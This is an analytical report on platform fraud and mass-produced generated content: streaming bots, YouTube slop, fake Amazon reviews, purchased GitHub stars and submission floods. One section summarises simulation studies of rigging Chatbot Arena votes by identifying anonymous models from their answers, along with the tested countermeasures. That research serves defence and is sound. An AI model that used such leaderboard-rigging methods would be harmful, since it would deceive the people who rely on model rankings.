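
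The threshold's effect on honest musicians is in dispute. Hypebot's *Spotify Responds* reports an estimate that 87% of all tracks fell below it, more than half of them with ten plays or fewer. *Sound Bias*, a study of 42,000 observations over 21 months, found that growth in market share fell by 20% among artists with 10,000 to 100,000 listeners. That result is hard to attribute to the threshold, since many of those artists' tracks presumably met it. Spotify also introduced penalties for artificial streaming and new rules for noise recordings in the same package, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Changes to Spotify’s royalty model, including the 1,000 annual streams royalty policy* (2024).

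### When the fraudster doesn't pay the fee

The user-centric rule limits what a fake account can earn to about one subscription fee. This deters only people who have paid the fee themselves and want to make a profit.

Somebody who subscribes with a stolen card pays nothing, so the $7 in royalties from a $10 subscription is all profit until the cardholder disputes the charge. A money launderer may accept losing $3 to make the other $7 look like legitimate royalty income. The rule still stops each stolen card from drawing on other subscribers' money, but the service has to catch the payment fraud by other means. Deezer (2023) said that its algorithm, which flagged about 7% of plays as fraudulent in 2022, looked for payment fraud as well as fake accounts.

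The user-centric rule can be worse than the pro-rata rule when accounts are hijacked. Suppose a subscriber plays 20 songs a month on a service where the average is 600. A hijacker who adds 180 plays takes nine tenths of that subscriber's $7, or $6.30. Under the pro-rata rule, the same 180 plays would earn about $2.10, and the hijacker would need 540 plays to earn $6.30. The most valuable accounts to steal would be those whose owners hardly use them. If the owner has forgotten the account, the hijacker could collect the full $7 with a single play. This does not violate bribery-proofness, which limits the gain to one fee per account but assumes that the briber paid that fee.

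Ad-funded tiers raise the same difficulty because their accounts are free. Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Yu includes these tiers. MusicRadar's *SoundCloud introduces fan-powered royalties* explains that SoundCloud, a music streaming service, divides the advertising revenue from each listener among the artists that person plays. A bot on such a tier can't take money that other listeners brought in, but it can still collect whatever advertisers paid to reach it. The loss therefore moves from musicians to advertisers.

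The argument doesn't cover generated songs that real people play. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57% of people have fully generated songs in their playlists, according to Deezer's data, while 74% of streaming users think they have none. Both rules pay for those plays, and the user-centric rule may pay much more. If a listener hears 50 songs a month, a generated track in their playlist earns 14 cents a play under that rule, against about one cent under the pro-rata rule at Deezer's average. Uploaders who target inattentive, occasional listeners with large numbers of generated songs could therefore profit from a switch to the user-centric rule.

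### What happened when services tried

SoundCloud adopted the user-centric rule in April 2021 for independent artists who earn money directly through it, and a year later it was paying 135,000 of them this way, according to Music Business Worldwide's *135,000 artists are now getting paid through SoundCloud’s fan-powered royalties platform* (2022). The German company Pro Musik compared the two rules for 50,300 SoundCloud artists, using listening data from 1.5 million people between May and October 2022. Music Business Worldwide's *User-centric* reports that 29.3% of artists earned at least 40% more under the user-centric rule and 38.8% earned at least 40% less. The artists who gained tended to have many listeners relative to their plays, as Bo did before he bought the bot, when he had as many listeners as Ada but only a third of her plays.

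Only 41.5% of artists gained in that study, compared with 56% in an earlier study of 118,000 SoundCloud artists by the research firm MIDiA. MIDiA also praised the rule for catching bots. That is a reasonable inference from the formula, but these figures measure how royalties moved between artists, not whether fraud fell.

Deezer has tried a hybrid. Its "artist-centric" system, which it developed with Universal Music Group and launched in France in late 2023, keeps the common pool but counts at most 1,000 plays a month from each user. If a user plays 2,000 songs in a month, each play counts as half, as Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer’s ‘artist-centric’ model now has a new ‘user-centric’ element* explains. Deezer's chief executive at the time called listening above the 1,000-play limit "very prone to abuse", according to RouteNote's *Deezer’s CEO reveals new dimension to royalty changes*.

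Yu's arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the cap's effect. With an average of 600 plays and *b* = 0.7, a bot at Smith's forecast rate would bring in about 22 fees a month without a cap and about 1.2 with it. If running the bot costs 1.1 fees, the cap removes nearly all of the profit. Setting the cap at 900 would make the bot lose money, at least before accounting for family plans and the slight increase in the value of every other play when real heavy users are capped. The cap also makes a fan who plays one band all day count for less, an objection that Complete Music Update (2025) raises.

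Deezer's bonuses, however, can reward fake listening. A play counts double if the listener searched for the song, and double again if the artist has more than 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 listeners. A bot farm could meet both conditions, since software can search for songs and Smith had 1,040 accounts in 2017. Deezer's public description doesn't make clear whether the bonuses can lift an account above the cap, which makes a large difference to what a bot farm could earn.

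Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, considers the user-centric rule fairer overall and wants to be able to switch to it by the end of 2027 (Schlinger, 2026, *Deezer-CEO will bis Ende 2027 auf User Centric umstellen können*). The company says it already distributes about a third of its royalties this way, but the major record companies have not confirmed the date (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer veut changer la façon dont les artistes sont payés*). They have reason to hesitate, because a French study from 2021 estimated that the ten most popular artists on Deezer would lose 17.2% of their royalties under the user-centric rule, far more than anyone thinks one fraudster on Michael Smith's scale could take from them.

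## How do mass-produced videos, posts and web pages reach real audiences?

Michael Smith used bots as his audience, but most people who mass-produce videos, posts and web pages need real viewers. Few of them have a following when they start, so they rely on a platform's ranking system, the software that decides what each person sees, to find viewers.

### How a new video gets its first viewers

A video from an unknown channel has no viewing record, so a typical recommender tests it in stages. The recommender uses the title, topic and channel to predict who might like the video, shows it to a small group of those people, and measures how many click, how long they watch and whether they share it. If the results compare well with those of similar videos, the recommender shows the video to a larger group and measures again. After several successful rounds, the video may reach millions of people.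 Videos that fail early get few further views.

Luck matters most in the first test, because the group is small. Suppose a recommender shows each new video to 300 people and promotes it if at least 45% watch to the end. A dull video that 40% of people would finish has about a 4% chance of passing. Of a thousand such videos, about 40 would reach the second test. If that test uses 3,000 viewers, practically none of the 40 will pass, because luck averages out in a larger group. By then the thousand videos have collected about 420,000 views. At $2 per thousand views they have earned $840, so a producer who spent less than 84 cents on each has made a profit even though none became popular.

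Some cheap videos will also succeed on merit. Suppose a carefully made video costs $500 and has a 1 in 40 chance of a large audience, while a generated one costs $2 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The careful video is 25 times as likely to succeed but costs 250 times as much, so the same budget produces, on average, ten times as many successes if spent on generated videos. Careful work is the better investment only if it raises the odds by a larger factor than the cost, or if its successes earn more, perhaps because viewers come back.

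Indicator found 26 YouTube channels that used false claims and generated material to profit from the trial of the musician Sean "Diddy" Combs. Their roughly 900 videos drew nearly 70 million views in 12 months, or about 78,000 each. At $2 per thousand views, each video would have earned about $155. Michigan Public (2025) interviewed a student who spent one or two hours on each generated video and earned $9,000 in his best month, more than a year's pay in the entry-level job he expected after graduating.

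### How much generated content people see

The most widely quoted figures for video come from Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, searched by hand for "slop", a common name for low-quality generated content, among the 100 top trending YouTube channels in each country. Daily Dot's *Make it stop* reports that 278 of the 15,000 channels were slop channels, which together had 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and estimated revenue of $117 million a year. Dömös (2026), in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*, adds that these 278 channels posted only generated videos.

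The revenue figure is much less reliable than the view count. Kapwing had no payment records, so it used the midpoints of estimates from Social Blade, a website that tracks channel statistics. It estimated that the Indian channel Bandar Apna Dost earns $4.25 million a year on 2.07 billion views, and the South Korean channel Three Minutes Wisdom $4.04 million on 2.02 billion. Both come to about $2 per thousand views, so the estimates are little more than view counts multiplied by a standard rate. That rate is probably too high for channels that mainly post Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, which usually earn much less per view than long ones.

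A sample of leading channels also leaves out the failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often mass production works. Three Minutes Wisdom had only 140 videos, averaging more than 14 million views each. Bandar Apna Dost had more than 500, many of them variations on the same set-ups. The biggest channels seem to owe their success more to a formula that worked than to the number of videos they posted.

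Kapwing also opened a new account and recorded the first 500 Shorts that appeared. It classed 104 of them, or 21%, as generated. This figure covers only what one new user saw in one feed, so it doesn't support Daily Dot's headline claim that 20% of YouTube videos are slop. The share of uploads that are generated could be much higher or lower, and so could the share of what established users watch.

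Generated articles appear to make up a smaller share of Google's results than of all new articles published. In 2025 Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It estimated that about half of new articles were mostly generated by late 2024, after which the share levelled off. Among articles that appeared in Google's results, the share was only 14%. The detector wrongly flagged about 4% of articles that predated ChatGPT. Correcting for those errors lowers the 14% to about 10% but barely changes the estimate for all new articles. Estimates vary even more with the definition of "generated". Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, found some generated text in 74% of new pages in April 2025, but classed only 2.5% as entirely generated.

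Even a small share can mean a large audience. In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 generated images. One image was among the platform's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views. Facebook was showing such images to people who did not follow the pages.

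The same probably happens on YouTube. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels that imitated news reports and sometimes included invented events. The channels had close to two million subscribers, who would have had to watch about a thousand videos each to account for all the views. Most viewers therefore probably found the videos through recommendations or searches.

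### When ranking by engagement fails viewers

Ranking by engagement might seem to favour good work, since people tend to watch good videos for longer. The trouble is that clickbait and outrage also raise engagement, and usually cost less. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model what creators do in that situation. In their simplest example, each creator makes one item and chooses its quality *x* and its level of tricks *y*. The item's engagement, its cost to the creator and its benefit to a viewer are

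engagement = *x* + *y*,

cost = *x* + *γy*,

benefit = *x* – *y*/*t* + *α*.

Here *γ* is below 1, so tricks take less effort than quality. Viewers with a higher *t* tolerate tricks better, and *α* is the benefit they would get from an item made with no effort. Viewers would skip any item with a benefit below zero, so the platform recommends the one with the highest engagement among the rest. A recommendation is worth 1 to the creator.

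Let *α* = 1 and *t* = 2, and suppose tricks are free. A creator with a video of quality 0.5 can add tricks up to *y* = 3 before viewers lose interest. The video's engagement is then 3.5, and its benefit to viewers is 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0. A rival with the same quality who stops at *y* = 2 gives viewers a benefit of 0.5 but loses the recommendation because engagement is only 2.5. Competition therefore pushes creators to add tricks until watching is barely worthwhile. If the platform chose at random, creators would have no reason to improve quality or add tricks, and viewers would get a benefit of 1 from each plain video.

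Immorlica and colleagues prove that when *α* is positive and all viewers have the same tolerance, ranking by engagement leaves viewers worse off than random recommendations. When tolerance varies, either method can be better for viewers.

In the worked example, quality is no lower than it would be if the platform could rank by quality directly, but viewers lose because the tricks cancel out the benefit of that quality. Quality falls in two other cases. If tricks become harder to produce but remain easier than quality, creators still need them to compete and have less left to put into quality. A platform can therefore make things worse by making clickbait slightly harder to produce. Quality can also fall when viewers differ sharply in their tolerance for tricks. Each creator then aims at one group, and the small audience they can win doesn't justify much effort. Creators of niche generated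 content face a similar calculation.

The model allows only one item per creator, so it explains the tricks creators use better than the volume of content they produce. The evidence from real posts is also modest. In survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, Immorlica and colleagues found that angrier tweets tended to have more likes, as their theory predicts, but the correlation in the engagement-ranked feed was only 0.13. They also used likes to measure quality, which is questionable because likes are a form of engagement.

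### Paying people to post

Some platforms also pay creators directly for engagement. Facebook's invitation-only performance bonus paid them for posts that drew reactions. In 2024 the news site 404 Media traced many of the strange generated images on Facebook to people in countries such as India, Vietnam and the Philippines, who taught one another how to earn the bonus. A payment in dollars is a stronger incentive where wages are low. In July 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would cut the reach and income of accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's posts. That rule doesn't easily catch newly generated images, because nobody has posted them before.

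Outside companies also paid for posts on X. Their "InfoFi" apps gave users tokens and perks for promoting cryptocurrency projects, as Social Media Today explains. On January 15, 2026, X banned these apps and cut off their access to its data. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed them for a flood of generated posts and spam replies. He expected the service to improve "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore", according to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026). Banning the apps had an advantage over filtering because X did not have to judge individual posts.

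X's own payouts may have had a similar effect. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) examined posts that X had classified as Japanese and found 734,173 Chinese-language accounts that mostly posted the same texts. Their activity jumped on November 13, 2024, five days after X began to base creators' pay on engagement from paying subscribers instead of ads shown among replies. During the surge, 2.4% of their text posts contained words about the payout scheme, compared with 0.3% for other Chinese-language accounts.

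The link is tentative because other Chinese-language accounts also became about seven times as active that day, which may reflect a change in how X classified posts. Another surge, in May 2025, followed no known rule change. Half of the repetitive accounts lasted less than two days, too short to build the audience X requires before it pays an account, so they could have profited only by boosting other accounts. Most of the reactions they received came from within their own network, so their audience was largely faked.

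### What YouTube refuses to pay for

YouTube doesn't ban generated video. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) finds that eight platforms, including YouTube, Facebook and TikTok, explicitly apply their existing content rules to generated posts. YouTube also has rules on which channels may earn money, and until July 2026 YouTube barred "inauthentic content", meaning mass-produced or repetitive videos. YouTube now lists three categories:

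- generic or repetitive content, such as videos that put characters in the same situation again and again with the same outcome;
- unsatisfying or off-putting content, such as a series about animals in exaggerated distress, or realistic footage of a disaster that never happened;
- AI personas that pose as human experts on sensitive topics such as health, law, finance or politics.

The wording of YouTube's monetization rules has become broader, although according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026), a spokesperson said the rules themselves had not changed. The old text allowed a channel to earn money if an average viewer could clearly tell its videos apart. Under the new text, each video should also offer "creative, educational, or other value". The old test was becoming too easy to pass because a language model can readily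 make a thousand scripts differ. The new test depends much more on a reviewer's taste, and with more than 20 million uploads a day, reviewers can look at only a few videos from each channel.

Loss of payment also doesn't stop YouTube from recommending a video. In August 2026, after the clarification, *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) reported that channels that invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-led American states were still getting huge numbers of views. A channel with political aims may not need ad money, and others can earn money in other ways. Three Minutes Wisdom's profile, for example, carried what looked like a commission link to a large online retailer.

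### Removing channels, and the people caught by mistake

Deleting a channel ends all of its income on the platform. In January 2026, 16 of Kapwing's 100 most-subscribed slop channels disappeared or lost their videos. They had 4.7 billion views between them. Some reports said that YouTube had terminated all 16, but Net Influencer gives a more careful count of 11 deleted channels and five that were still active but empty. YouTube confirmed only that it had terminated several for breaking its spam policies, according to IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?*

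Google researchers describe a system that works on a much larger scale. In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that it removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters over six months at an unnamed "major Online Video Platform". It looks for accounts that appear related and post similar synthetic material, then removes the whole cluster. This is a sensible response to generative AI, because a producer can easily vary the videos but may still run every channel from the same equipment or script.

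Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* reports that fewer than 1% of the removals were overturned. The share of mistaken removals could be higher, because the overturn rate leaves out owners who never appealed or whose appeals failed. If only one in ten mistaken removals were overturned, an overturn rate of 1% would mean that 10% of all removals were mistaken. An honest media company with several channels could be at particular risk, since it may use the same templates, equipment and upload times for all of them.

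*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who make their own videos without appearing in them believe YouTube's recommender now favours hosts on camera, which hurts "faceless" channels even when people do all the work. If they are right, a visible face is a poor test of human work, because a generated presenter would pass it and a historian who narrates over maps would fail.

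YouTube says publicly that its rules target mass production rather than AI or faceless videos, and that AI-assisted work with real human input can still earn money. The written rules partly support this. A creator who reuses material from elsewhere can appear in the video or explain what they added. But YouTube may stop paying an entire channel if its reviewers "cannot clearly tell" who made the content, and faceless creators have more trouble proving that they made it. The payment rules also don't control who gets recommended, so YouTube's answer doesn't resolve the complaint about recommendations.

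YouTube is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video seems like AI slop. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that even sparse feedback about quality could help a platform rank videos better than it could using engagement alone. But asking about slop may be the wrong way to get that feedback, because a viewer who mistakes a plain human narrator for a synthetic one could give an honest video a bad score. Asking whether the video was worth watching would avoid this problem, since viewers wouldn't have to guess how it was made.

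### Google Search and scaled content abuse

Publishing in volume also works for search, because a page that answers a rare query may have hardly any rivals, while a new page about a popular subject competes with thousands of established ones. Producers can therefore publish a page for each of 10,000 rare queries and collect a few visits from each.

Google's spam rules used to focus on automatically generated text. In March 2024 it introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which covers large numbers of pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, whether software or people wrote them. Google therefore doesn't have to prove that a model wrote a page, but it still has to infer the publisher's purpose. Within days, it manually removed some sites from its results. In April 2024 it said that its ranking changes and new spam rules had together reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search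 results by 45%, a figure that outsiders could not check. It released further spam updates, including one in August 2025.

Sites with large amounts of generated text often grow rapidly, peak and then fall steeply once Google has gathered enough evidence, according to search analysts cited by Fstoppers who track such sites. A site that costs $500 to build and earns $200 a month makes a profit if it survives for three months, even if Google then removes it permanently. Faster detection would deter such sites more than a harsher penalty, since the owner can abandon the old site and build another.

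### Platforms that also supply the tools

YouTube's owner, Google, makes the video generator Veo, and *Dream machine* (2026) lists YouTube Shorts among the outlets for Veo's videos. YouTube therefore encourages people to generate videos while deciding which of them deserve an audience and payment. Kapwing quotes YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, as saying that a video that is 75% generated is not necessarily better or worse than one that is 5% generated. That position is reasonable, and a rule against repetition is fairer than a ban on a tool, but it is also the position that best suits a company with a video generator to promote.

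Slop that keeps people watching gives YouTube more space for ads, but advertisers may object to appearing beside it. YouTube can also run ads on videos from channels outside its payment programme and keep the revenue, so it doesn't necessarily lose money when it stops paying a creator, but it does when it deletes the channel.

Constantin also reports a worry that Google might use the survey ratings to train its own video models. Ratings of which videos look like slop could help Google make generated videos that look less like slop. YouTube could reduce these suspicions by ruling out training on the ratings and by regularly publishing generated video's share of uploads and viewing time, as Deezer does for music.

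## How are reviews, stars and votes faked?

People use ratings, stars and votes to decide what to buy or install, and websites use them to decide what to show first. A seller can profit from a single fake review if it brings in two or three extra customers, whereas a video producer needs thousands of views to earn a few dollars.

### Why early ratings matter most

Suppose a site displays the simple average of a product's ratings. If *N* reviews average *a* stars and the seller adds *k* fake five-star reviews, the average rises by

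*k*(5 − *a*) ÷ (*N* + *k*).

Five fake five-star reviews raise the average of a product with ten reviews from 3.4 to 3.9. If the product already has 1,000 reviews with the same average, five fakes raise it only to about 3.408, which no shopper would notice. The seller would need 500 fakes to reach 3.9.

This arithmetic suggests that the customers for fake reviews should be new or badly rated products. On Amazon, most of them were neither.

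### How sellers buy Amazon reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) directly observed sellers buying fake reviews, whereas earlier researchers had mostly inferred the purchases from suspicious patterns. Sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. On an average day in 2020 the study found about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews. A recruit buys the product on Amazon, posts a five-star review and then receives a full refund through PayPal. For about 15% of products the seller added a cash commission, averaging $6.24.

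Research assistants picked posts from these groups roughly at random and identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. The team tracked their reviews, prices and sales ranks. Only 94 of the products had sought reviews in their first month on Amazon. The median product already had 45 reviews, and the average rating was 4.4 stars, slightly above that of competing products.

Five fake five-star reviews would lift a product with 45 reviews from 4.4 stars to only 4.46, so a seller who buys them probably wants more than a higher average. During the fake-review campaigns, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and the products moved up Amazon's search results. They largely kept those positions for two months after the campaigns ended.

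The main cost of a fake review is the product. For an item that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, in a category where Amazon's commission is 8%, one fake review costs the seller about $19 after the refund, sales tax and fees. A genuine sale earns $8, so the seller breaks even after 2.4 extra sales. If the item costs $20 to make, a fake review costs about $24 and a genuine sale earns $3, so breaking even takes 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore more profitable for products with high markups. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio associate high markups with low quality, although an efficient manufacturer can have a high markup too.

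The products' average weekly rating rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then began to slip within two weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Meanwhile, sellers advertised more and cut prices, so the reviews may not explain the whole increase. To separate the effects, the researchers used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought reviews just before this period got little benefit from them but otherwise behaved like the rest, so they served as a comparison group. The comparison still showed that fake reviews had a large effect on sales.

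After the fake-review campaigns ended, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for young products. Average ratings ended up lower than when the campaigns began, though earlier campaigns that nobody observed may have inflated the starting ratings and so exaggerated the drop. The new one-star reviews also contained more complaints about product quality, as one would expect if buyers had been misled. These findings count against the argument, made by some economists, that fake reviews can work like advertising by helping good products get noticed.

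### What generated reviews change

A language model can save the recruit a few minutes by writing the review, but the seller still spends $19. Generated text probably matters more on sites that let people review a hotel or restaurant without proof of a visit, because a fake review there requires only text and an account.

Readers are unlikely to notice that a review is generated. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people who tried to tell real product reviews from generated ones were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Language models did no better, and sometimes worse, though they made different kinds of mistakes. A platform doesn't have to rely on the wording alone, because it also knows which account posted the review, when, and what else that account has reviewed.

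### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub is the main website for sharing open-source software. Users can give a project, or repository, a star to bookmark it or show appreciation. Developers consult star counts when choosing software, and some investors use them to judge start-ups. Several merchants therefore sell stars, usually in batches of at least 50.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two patterns. The first was an account that starred a single repository, did almost nothing else and then became inactive. The second was a group of at least 50 accounts acting together on at least ten repositories, each of which got at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days. A seller who promises to deliver stars quickly from a limited stock of accounts can hardly avoid producing one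 of these patterns.

The search found 6 million suspected fake stars. Some had gone to popular projects that probably never bought any, since fake accounts may star well-known software to look normal. The researchers kept only repositories where suspected fakes exceeded 50 and made up most of the stars in at least one month, and also made up more than 10% of the repository's total. That left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.8 million stars. These were only about 1% of all stars, but in July 2024, the peak month, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign.

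By January 2025, about 90% of the suspected repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Their names often advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and most were probably malware in disguise. One that the researchers examined had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspect, and contained code that stole cryptocurrency. Among the suspected repositories that remained, the most common types after spam and malware were AI and blockchain projects.

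The high deletion rate is good evidence that the method finds bad repositories, but weaker evidence against a start-up whose project is still online, because GitHub may have deleted the others for spreading malware rather than buying stars. He, Kapravelos and colleagues point out that even a detector whose accusations were 99% correct would accuse about 180 innocent repositories. Innocent repositories seldom disappear, so most of those 180 would be among the 1,783 still online, making up roughly one in ten of them.

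Buying stars seems a poor way to promote legitimate software. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars in one month was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars. From the third month on, the association was slightly negative. These are correlations, and maintainers who buy stars may run worse projects. A long-term penalty would hardly matter to someone spreading malware, since 84% of the suspected repositories were active for less than ten days.

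### Rigged votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then gives every model *i* a rating *r*ᵢ such that the chance of it beating model *j* is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ))),

choosing the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. A high rank is valuable publicity for an AI company.

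Voting-based leaderboards hide models' names to prevent favouritism. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) shows that a chosen model's answers can still be identified with about 95% accuracy from little more than the words they contain. The paper then simulates an attacker using a copy of the site's past votes. Lifting a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, while lifting one from 129th to 125th took 381, because low-ranked models tend to have fewer genuine votes. The attacker also had to go through comparisons in which the chosen model did not appear, about 206,000 in the first case and 24,000 in the second.

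Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a favoured model can also gain from rigged votes in comparisons that don't include it. The site calculates all the ratings together, so voting against a rival when it is compared with any third model can lower the rival's rating and let the favoured model overtake it. With 20,000 new votes and every model's identity known, voting only in comparisons that included the favoured model raised it by about four places on average, while rigging every vote raised it by about ten. Some models gained a place after only a few hundred rigged votes.

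Both teams worked in simulation, and Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no real attempts. Min and colleagues tested three countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Effect in simulation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts that repeat the same choice 100 times in a row | Removed about 80% of the gain from a simple attack | Varied votes avoid it |
| Flag accounts whose votes differ from those of normal users | Caught random voting and one of the advanced attacks | Adding about 20% normal votes cut detection to 20% |
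| Discard votes in which a model with over a 70% chance of winning lost | Cut the gain from about ten places to six or seven | Also discards honest votes |

The last measure can also distort the ratings. If a favourite really loses 30% of its comparisons with a weaker model, discarding those losses makes the favourite look unbeatable. The filter would also slow the rise of a model whose early rating was too low.

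Raising the attacker's costs looks more promising. Huang and colleagues estimate that attacking a site without defences costs about $440, nearly all of it for training software to recognise the model. If the site required a login and allowed 100 comparisons per account, moving the model from fifth to first place would take 2,060 accounts. That would be a serious obstacle at $10 per account but a minor one at 10 cents.

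Refusing repeated prompts might cost an attacker an extra $2.20 per comparison, or about $450,000 for the same climb, if they have to train new software for every prompt. But Min and colleagues trained a single classifier on 25 models, and it identified the right one 79% of the time on prompts outside its training data, so getting round this rule could cost far less.

### The bots at Digg

Digg, a once-popular site where users vote on links, opened a new public version in January 2026 and shut it down two months later. Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026) says that spammers arrived within hours because Google still gave weight to links from the site. They could therefore profit from a post even if no Digg user read it. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but these measures failed. Chief executive Justin Mezzell said that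 without trustworthy votes and comments, "you've lost the foundation a community platform is built on" (Singh, 2026, *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*).

Like a product with ten reviews, a new site is especially vulnerable because it has few genuine votes to outweigh the fakes. But bots may not have been the main cause of Digg's closure. The same statement also cites the difficulty of drawing people away from established communities, and Digg did not publish figures showing which problem did more damage.

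In May 2026 Digg returned as an aggregator of AI news. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that it follows 1,000 researchers, investors and media figures, selected using their connections on X. Nobody can join that group by registering another account, so the new design removes the easiest attack, but it also gives up the open vote that made Digg distinctive. Kevin Rose, Digg's founder and now its chief executive, did not explain how the site would keep bots out.

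### Which defences work

Requiring a verified purchase raises the price of a fake review from almost nothing to the $19 in the earlier example. It also protects sellers from fake one-star reviews, because an attacker has to pay full price for a competitor's product. But shoppers can learn very little from the label. Among the products that He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio tracked, 98% of the reviews Amazon deleted came from verified purchases, compared with 96% of those it left up.

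Weighting by account history makes cheating harder, but fraudsters have already adapted. The Facebook sellers recruited only people with American accounts and a record of past reviews. On GitHub, 78% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns did almost nothing except give stars, so weighting could remove most of their influence. Another 15% had a more realistic mix of activity, and the researchers could not always tell whether real people ran them. Weighting also makes old accounts more valuable to buy and gives honest newcomers less influence. He, Kapravelos and colleagues suggest giving more weight to developers who use the software, which seems better because real use is harder to fake than a long history of clicks.

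Delaying when ratings count would work best against short-lived schemes. If GitHub ignored stars for their first 30 days, most of the suspected malware repositories would be gone before their stars counted. On Amazon, a delay would help only if the company used the time to find fakes. Amazon eventually deleted roughly half the reviews of the products in the study, but this took more than 100 days on average, and the boost in ratings had long passed by then. Holding every review for 100 days would be unfair to new sellers and could hide warnings about dangerous goods. It might be better to publish reviews at once but wait before letting them affect search position.

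Graph analysis, which looks at who reviews what, has the strongest evidence behind it. The lockstep search on GitHub is one example. Together with the search for accounts that starred one repository and went silent, it found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) applies the same idea to Amazon, where products with bought reviews tend to share reviewers. A merchant can easily rewrite a review, but would need more accounts or slower delivery to break up these clusters. But students on a programming course might also star the same ten projects in a month, and a rival could buy stars for a competitor to get it into trouble. It is therefore safer to ignore suspicious stars than to punish the project that received them.

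Legal bans can make fraud riskier even when it is hard to detect. In August 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule that bans fake reviews, including generated ones, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The rule took effect that October, and the maximum penalty in 2025 was about $53,000 per violation. If a fake review for the $25 product brings in five extra sales, the seller makes about $21 after paying for the review, so even a 1 in 2,500 chance of the full penalty would wipe out the expected profit.

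That calculation assumes the seller expects to pay the penalty. Trademark records allowed He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio to trace the sellers of some Amazon products, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China, where an American penalty is hard to collect. The FTC rule also generally exempts sites that merely host other people's reviews. In December 2025 the agency sent warning letters to ten companies and withdrew its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing service it had accused of generating detailed reviews with invented facts.

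Britain's ban on fake reviews, in force since April 2025, also requires sites to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. Google and Amazon promised the authority in 2025 to do more against fake reviews, though both promises came out of investigations under the older law. Making platforms responsible is probably more effective than pursuing sellers one by one, because a platform can see the purchase records and reviewer networks needed to find the fakes, and can't disappear and reopen under another name.

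## Do fees, deposits and limits protect people who must read every submission?

Software can count stars and votes, but magazine editors, conference reviewers, employers and the people who check reports of security flaws have to read submissions to judge how good they are. They reward some submissions with money, publication or a job, and they have limited time to read.

Suppose a submission takes a minute to generate and an hour to judge. One person could send 480 submissions in an eight-hour day, and judging them would take a full-time reader 12 weeks, even if every one were rejected.

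If *n* submissions arrive each week, each takes *t* hours to judge, and the readers have *H* hours between them, a backlog grows whenever *n* × *t* exceeds *H*. If a share *s* of the submissions is good, finding each good one takes *t*/*s* hours. A fall in *s* from 15% to 5% therefore triples the time needed to find a good submission, even if the good ones are as good as before.

### Clarkesworld's second queue

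Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine that considers stories from anyone, closed submissions on February 20, 2023. It had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023). Neil Clarke, the editor, had no solution at the time. Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023) quotes him as saying that detectors were unreliable and that charging for submissions would sacrifice too many legitimate authors.

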